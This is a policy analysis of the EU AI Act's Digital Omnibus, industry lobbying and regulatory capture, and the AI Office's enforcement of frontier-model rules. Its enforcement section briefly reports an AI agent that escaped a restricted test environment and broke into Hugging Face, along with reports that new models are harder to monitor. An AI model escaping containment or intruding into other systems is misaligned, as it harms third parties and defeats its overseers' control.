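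The Commission and the Council wanted to give developers of generative AI systems already on the market six extra months, until 2 February 2027, to mark their output as artificial. The Parliament wanted to give them three. The institutions settled on four, so the deadline passed on 2 December 2026.

The AI Office gained more control over the largest companies, with sole responsibility for most AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. A large company may prefer one regulator to 27, but the AI Office can inspect its premises, examine its data and impose fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

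### Why companies still complained

Banks were among the firms that welcomed the extra time (Clancy, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, June 2026). They use AI for credit scoring, an Annex III area. But from August 2026 they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

Other businesses were less pleased. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies. The interviewees found the EU's simplification drive too slow, too costly and too complicated. Martynas Barysas of BusinessEurope said the effort to cut burdens was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. These complaints concern about a dozen bills, on subjects from farming to defence, so they are only loosely related to AI. Companies also had a reason to sound dissatisfied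 in July 2026, because the bill on data law was not yet settled.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU only gained time. This criticism of the changes is largely right for most Annex III systems. The Omnibus simplified some paperwork for smaller firms and widened the use of sensitive data, but it barely changed the requirements on risk management, human oversight and accuracy. A company that sells recruitment software will have to meet nearly the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026. The criticism fits machinery makers less well, since the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to their products.

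## What the record predicts for future rules on frontier models

The Digital Omnibus kept the main duties for models with systemic risk. The next changes will probably come through decisions that attract less notice than a new law: a revised Code of Practice, a different compute threshold, technical standards, the choice of outside evaluators, and the AI Office's approach to enforcement. The Act's history gives some idea of where developers are most likely to get their way.

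### Five conditions for industry success

Industry might be expected to do well under five conditions. The table gives one episode that fits each condition and one that does not.

| Condition | Episode that fits | Episode that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Little public attention | Lawmakers added the high-risk exemption while most press coverage was about chatbots | Negotiators narrowed the duties for foundation models in late 2023, amid heavy press coverage |
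| Technical bodies do the drafting | The Code's chairs let providers publish a model card instead of a safety report | The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that large companies reportedly wanted |
| A few regulated firms hold the key knowledge | The chairs made discrimination an optional risk after model providers asked for this | Providers asked twice for voluntary outside evaluation, but the Code still requires it |
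| Allied governments | France, Germany and Italy helped to weaken the duties for most models | The US government asked for a pause, but the duties for general-purpose models began on time |
| A credible threat to refuse or leave | Meta and Google cast doubt on signing the Code, and the third draft was weaker on several points | OpenAI's chief executive spoke of leaving Europe in May 2023, and MEPs voted for new duties weeks later |

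The fate of ISO/IEC 42001, one of the exceptions, suggests that technical drafting helps industry most when nobody with authority checks the result.

OpenAI would have given up a large market by carrying out its threat to leave Europe, whereas a company that refuses to sign a voluntary code can keep selling there. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* notes that several large providers had said they would not sign the Code's second draft, and that the third draft was somewhat better from their perspective.

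A sixth condition, that the Commission already wants to move in industry's direction, seems to fit the record better than any of these five. The Commission chose internal control in 2021 and proposed the delay in 2025, and industry got both. Industry lost on ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission opposed. But the Commission's support is not always enough. Lawmakers kept the duty to register exempted systems even though the Commission had proposed abolishing it.

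One law can support only a rough forecast. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the AI Act provides perhaps a dozen well-documented episodes. Many of these involved the same companies and officials, so they are not independent tests. It is also easy to find a condition that explains an outcome already known. The record can suggest that one decision is more exposed to lobbying than another, but it is too limited to support a specific probability, such as a 70% chance that developers will win.

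### The sustainability Omnibus

A second law makes the comparison a little less fragile. In February 2026 the EU adopted Omnibus I, which cut back two laws that require large companies to report on sustainability and to look for harm in their supply chains. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a study for Transparency International EU, examines who had access to the people who wrote and negotiated Omnibus I.

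The researchers used a database of all the lobby meetings that the Commission and the Parliament publish, matched to the Transparency Register. They covered Commission meetings from December 2024 and MEPs' meetings from July 2024, both until 1 October 2026. They also compared the final law with companies' lobbying positions.

The researchers' main finding concerns a closed meeting that the Commission held on 6 February 2025 instead of a public consultation. Businesses and their associations made up at least two thirds of the 110 organisations on the participant list. Only 13 described themselves as non-governmental organisations, and 12 were not in the register. The Commission did not publish the list, and the researchers obtained it 17 months later through an access-to-documents request.

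The pattern continued in private meetings. Less than 10% of the meetings held by the responsible commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis, his staff and the Parliament's rapporteur Jörgen Warborn were with non-governmental organisations. Less than 4% were with small firms or their representatives, although helping small firms was a main justification for the law.

Kergueno and colleagues conclude that the final law closely reflects the demands of a small group of companies. ExxonMobil, which met Dombrovskis the day before the closed meeting, later said that one of the two laws had been "modified because of our advocacy". This is unusually direct testimony, though the company may be exaggerating. The meeting counts measure only access, and Transparency International EU campaigns for stricter lobbying rules. In November 2025, the European Ombudsman separately found maladministration, which is stronger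 evidence that the procedure was flawed but does not show who changed which clause.

The case fits the first five conditions poorly. The two laws covered companies in many industries, no technical committee wrote the text, and no company could opt out by refusing to sign. Industry still did well after the Commission had decided to reduce the burden on business, which supports the sixth condition. The case also suggests that industry can succeed without scarce technical knowledge, which makes a future "simplification" of the rules for frontier models a larger risk than any single clause in the Code.

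According to the study, the Commission's new rules for preparing laws, set out in April 2026, let a single commissioner decide when to skip a consultation and do not require a balance of participants in closed meetings like the one in 2025. The study also found that Commission officials do not have to publish a meeting if the Commission itself asked for facts or expertise. Much of the AI Office's contact with model developers could fall under that exception.

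### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to investigate and fine model developers since 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the former rapporteur Brando Benifei criticised the EU for learning of the incident from a company's blog post.

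The break-in also exposed a gap in the law. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the models had escaped from a restricted test environment, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

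The gap in coverage for models that are not on the market matches an exemption Microsoft asked governments for in 2023. But product safety law normally applies once a product goes on sale, and lawmakers may have just followed that practice. The gap is also incomplete, because a developer has to inform the Commission once it knows that a model it is still building will belong to the upper tier.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative".

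On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents before.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

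The AI Office has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it has 145 staff, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Two days earlier, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would enlarge the whole office by about a quarter, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

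The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice. The AI Office may use its formal powers if these talks are not enough. Starting with talks is normal for a regulator and can solve problems quickly. But if neither side publishes the result, outsiders can't tell a weak settlement from a strong one.

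The five conditions support conflicting predictions for frontier models. The few companies that build these models know the most about them, and the US government is hostile to EU digital enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". But the incidents have attracted attention, and providers cannot opt out of the law as they can the Code.

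The AI Office will therefore probably act first, and most firmly, on cyberattacks and loss of control, where there have been visible incidents. Duties whose breach causes no publicly reported harm, such as testing for biological risks, are more likely to remain a matter for private talks. Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should not ignore those risks just because there had been no "warning shot". Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

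### Signs of capture in the coming decisions

Regulatory capture is a lasting state, so one concession would not prove it. The signs listed in the table would be convincing evidence of capture if several appeared and persisted through later revisions.

| Decision | What capture would look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Revision of the Code | Outside evaluation becomes optional, or providers need to report only confirmed incidents | The Code gains a duty that the main providers opposed in writing, such as publishing full safety reports |
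| Compute threshold | The number rises with no test of capability, so that a model as capable as the leading ones escapes the duties | The Commission puts a model below the threshold in the upper tier despite its developer's objections |
| Standards for general-purpose models | A standard only recommends outside evaluation but still gives a presumption of conformity | The Commission's request makes outside evaluation a requirement, or the Commission refuses to cite a weak standard |
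| Choice of outside evaluators | Providers may choose and pay the evaluator and veto its report | An evaluator publishes a critical report or causes a provider to postpone a release |
| Enforcement | Guidance accepts a provider's own statement as sufficient proof | The AI Office tests a model itself and orders a change that the provider resists |

A lack of fines would not be enough to show regulatory capture, because providers may comply after a warning. Researchers would need to know what the AI Office found and what the provider changed.

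### Revising the Code

The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises a review of the Code at least every two years, which means by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. The AI Office will invite signatories to sign each updated version, and they may withdraw at any time. Providers can therefore threaten not to sign each time the Code is revised.

The threat to withdraw is weaker than it was in 2025, because the AI Office can now demand documents from companies and fine them. Withdrawal would also attract attention after a year of incidents. But a joint refusal by several large providers would still strain the AI Office's small staff.

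Providers also have a permanent forum for discussing the Code, a taskforce that the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most signatories have joined, and that the taskforce can contribute to guidance documents and may collect views from outsiders. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed monitoring models after release, among other topics (CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*).

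Other groups sit on the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which met for only the second time on 16 November. Its members elected one co-chair from CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, and one from a Portuguese AI company. The forum advises on the whole Act, so it has less time for frontier models than the taskforce does.

A revision will probably keep some form of outside evaluation, since the duty survived two rounds of objections when the providers' threat was stronger. The exceptions are more vulnerable to industry pressure. A broader reading of the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models could cover most new versions without removing the duty. Such details attract little attention, and providers have most of the relevant data.

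Some groups could also push for stronger rules. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, the Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes companies and civil society groups, calls for more detail on external evaluations in future versions of the code. More detail would make the duty harder to evade, unless it consisted mainly of exceptions.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or were doing. Researchers can repeat this comparison for a revision of the Code to measure how much it requires beyond existing practice. If every new duty was already standard practice, the revision will have added little, although it could still stop companies from abandoning those practices.

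Guidance can change the Code's effect without giving providers a new text to sign. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It draws on practices in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist. Providers cannot block such a document by refusing to sign, so if refusal was their main source of influence, guidance should be stricter than the revised Code. If guidance is just as lenient, their influence probably has another source, such as their technical knowledge.

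### Moving the threshold

Models are still presumed to belong to the upper tier if their training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds through delegated acts as technology develops.

There is a good case for raising the threshold. The Code's chairs wrote, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that they had drafted the safety chapter assuming it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. They argued that the Act's definition concerns risks from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones.

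But a simple increase could exempt too many. Take a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. By the usual estimate, its training takes

6 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 operations,

six times the present threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover this model, even if better training methods had made it as capable as its larger rivals. The Commission could still place it in the upper tier, but it would have to make the case itself.

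Raising the threshold would help a developer just behind the frontier more than OpenAI or Google, whose largest models would probably stay above it. The relevant precedent is therefore the autumn of 2023, when national governments defended Mistral and Aleph Alpha. An increase is likely because the issue gets little attention and industry has governments on its side. Whether it amounts to a concession to industry depends on whether the Commission also adds indicators of capability, which the same article allows.

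The legal concept of "systemic risk" offers little protection by itself. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turned it into a flexible and uncertain legal category. That flexibility lets the Commission respond to a dangerous smaller model, but it also gives developers more to dispute.

### Standards and outside evaluators

Work on harmonised standards for general-purpose models has not begun. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the Commission had not yet requested any. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the Code first.

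The delay keeps the decision away from the standards committees, where multinationals can have several seats. It also leaves providers without a presumption of conformity. Large providers may therefore start asking for standards, especially if they expect the revised Code to be stricter. Small developers would also benefit from more legal certainty, so such a request would not be suspicious in itself.

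If the Commission does issue a request, the committee's working methods will affect who writes the standards. In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of its most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This was a sensible way to save time, but it favours people whose employers already pay them to attend. Standards for frontier models would be drafted under even more time pressure, and fewer people outside the companies that build these models have worked on them.

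Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, suggests that government AI safety institutes could supply public experts. Fort also notes that committees typically revise standards every five years, compared with every two years for the Code, so a concession in a standard could last longer.

The Commission's standardisation request will be the earliest useful evidence. Before issuing it, the Commission must consult the AI Board, where national governments are represented, and stakeholders including the Advisory Forum (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). If the request listed outside evaluation as mandatory, company experts would find it harder to remove later.

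Of these decisions, the choice of evaluators may be the most exposed to industry influence. The Code requires the provider to look for a qualified evaluator, but very few organisations can test the most capable models, and they need the provider's permission for deep access. An evaluator that gets most of its income from three developers can lose a third of that income by offending one. That risk can influence a report even if nobody gives an improper instruction.

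The AI Office has begun to build an alternative. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that a panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has been appointed to advise on testing. The AI Office can also demand access to a model. If it uses that access to repeat some of the providers' tests, a biased evaluator will be easier to spot.

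In a recent open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises in issue 115, The Future Society and the other signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They say the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

### Capture through costly rules

Capture can also work in the opposite direction, when large companies support strict rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Suppose a set of safety tests costs €10 million a year. This is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns €100 billion, and 10% for one that earns €100 million. The large company may welcome the tests even if they don't improve safety.

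Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that organised interests shape laws about particular technologies and that the resulting rules protect established firms, so Dickinson would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, uses the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", named for the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and the bootleggers who profited from them. The institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

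The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety rules meet the usual criteria for being vulnerable to capture. His argument is a good reason to examine who benefits from a rule, but many rules that industry has fought also meet those criteria.

In Europe, large companies mostly did not ask for costly rules. Google and Microsoft opposed duties for general-purpose AI in 2022. Microsoft later proposed a compute threshold that would put the heaviest duties on the largest models, including those of its partner OpenAI. In their joint paper, the providers sought to make outside evaluation optional and limit evaluators' access. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would have had reason to defend such duties if they also applied to those rivals.

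Small firms' representatives did not consistently want less regulation either. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance advised its members against BSA's letter in 2022, and after the Hugging Face break-in it complained that Europe's response "has been silence".

Some details do fit the theory. The providers' wording on outside assessment would have favoured companies with large safety teams, and companies that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 would have gained from a European rule based on it. In both cases, large companies sought an advantage by making their own compliance easier, without asking for new burdens on others.

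*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes a mechanism that matches the European record better. It argues that companies use "AI safety" to resist regulatory oversight, because voluntary evaluations and similar practices can steer regulators towards standards that industry controls. Google, Microsoft and Meta did something similar when they told the Commission that their corporate principles showed they could assess themselves. The three governments' plan for model cards without initial sanctions would have had the same effect. But voluntary practice can also lead to binding rules, as it did when the Code required safety frameworks that several companies already had.

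The threshold will test the costly-rules theory more clearly. If it stays at 10^25 while training runs grow, the duties will gradually reach smaller developers. The theory predicts that those developers will ask for a higher threshold, while the largest companies will defend the current one or say nothing. If the largest companies also campaign for an increase, that will be evidence against the theory.

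### Which safeguards address which weakness

Disclosure helps outsiders see who asked for a change. The register and the published records of meetings help only if they cover the meetings that matter, and the exception for contacts the Commission requests could hide many of those. Publishing drafts with reasons, as the chairs did with the Code's second draft, would achieve more. The AI Office could do the same for the next revision and publish a summary of each compliance dialogue that leaves out trade secrets.

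Conflict-of-interest rules address financial dependence, which matters most for evaluators and for contractors that summarise comments. A complete ban on industry ties would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. A workable rule might cap the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one developer and bar that developer from vetoing the evaluator's findings. Such rules would not ease a shortage of independent experts and could worsen it at first.

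More public technical staff would reduce the companies' knowledge advantage. Wei and colleagues recommended this based on their American interviews. With 38 people in the safety team and 5 to 15 providers to supervise, the AI Office has roughly three to eight safety staff per provider. The Parliament wanted the Omnibus to require adequate resources through a proposed Article 64(2a), which two researchers at the AI Standards Lab supported (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*). Staff numbers are easy to check, so they are a good early indicator. If the 2027 budget leaves out the new posts, the AI Office will depend more on what providers choose to explain.

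Funding helps civil society groups, which have less time than providers, to read drafts and attend meetings. But it is of little use where the rules deny these groups a vote or the chairs meet the providers alone. It would work best combined with a right to attend and deadlines that an organisation with one specialist can meet.

Having public authorities do the drafting, for example through common specifications, addresses the weakness of private committees. The sustainability Omnibus suggests that this is not enough on its own, since the Commission wrote that proposal itself after a closed meeting dominated by business. A Commission draft would serve the public better if the Commission also published the comments it received and had enough engineers to judge them.
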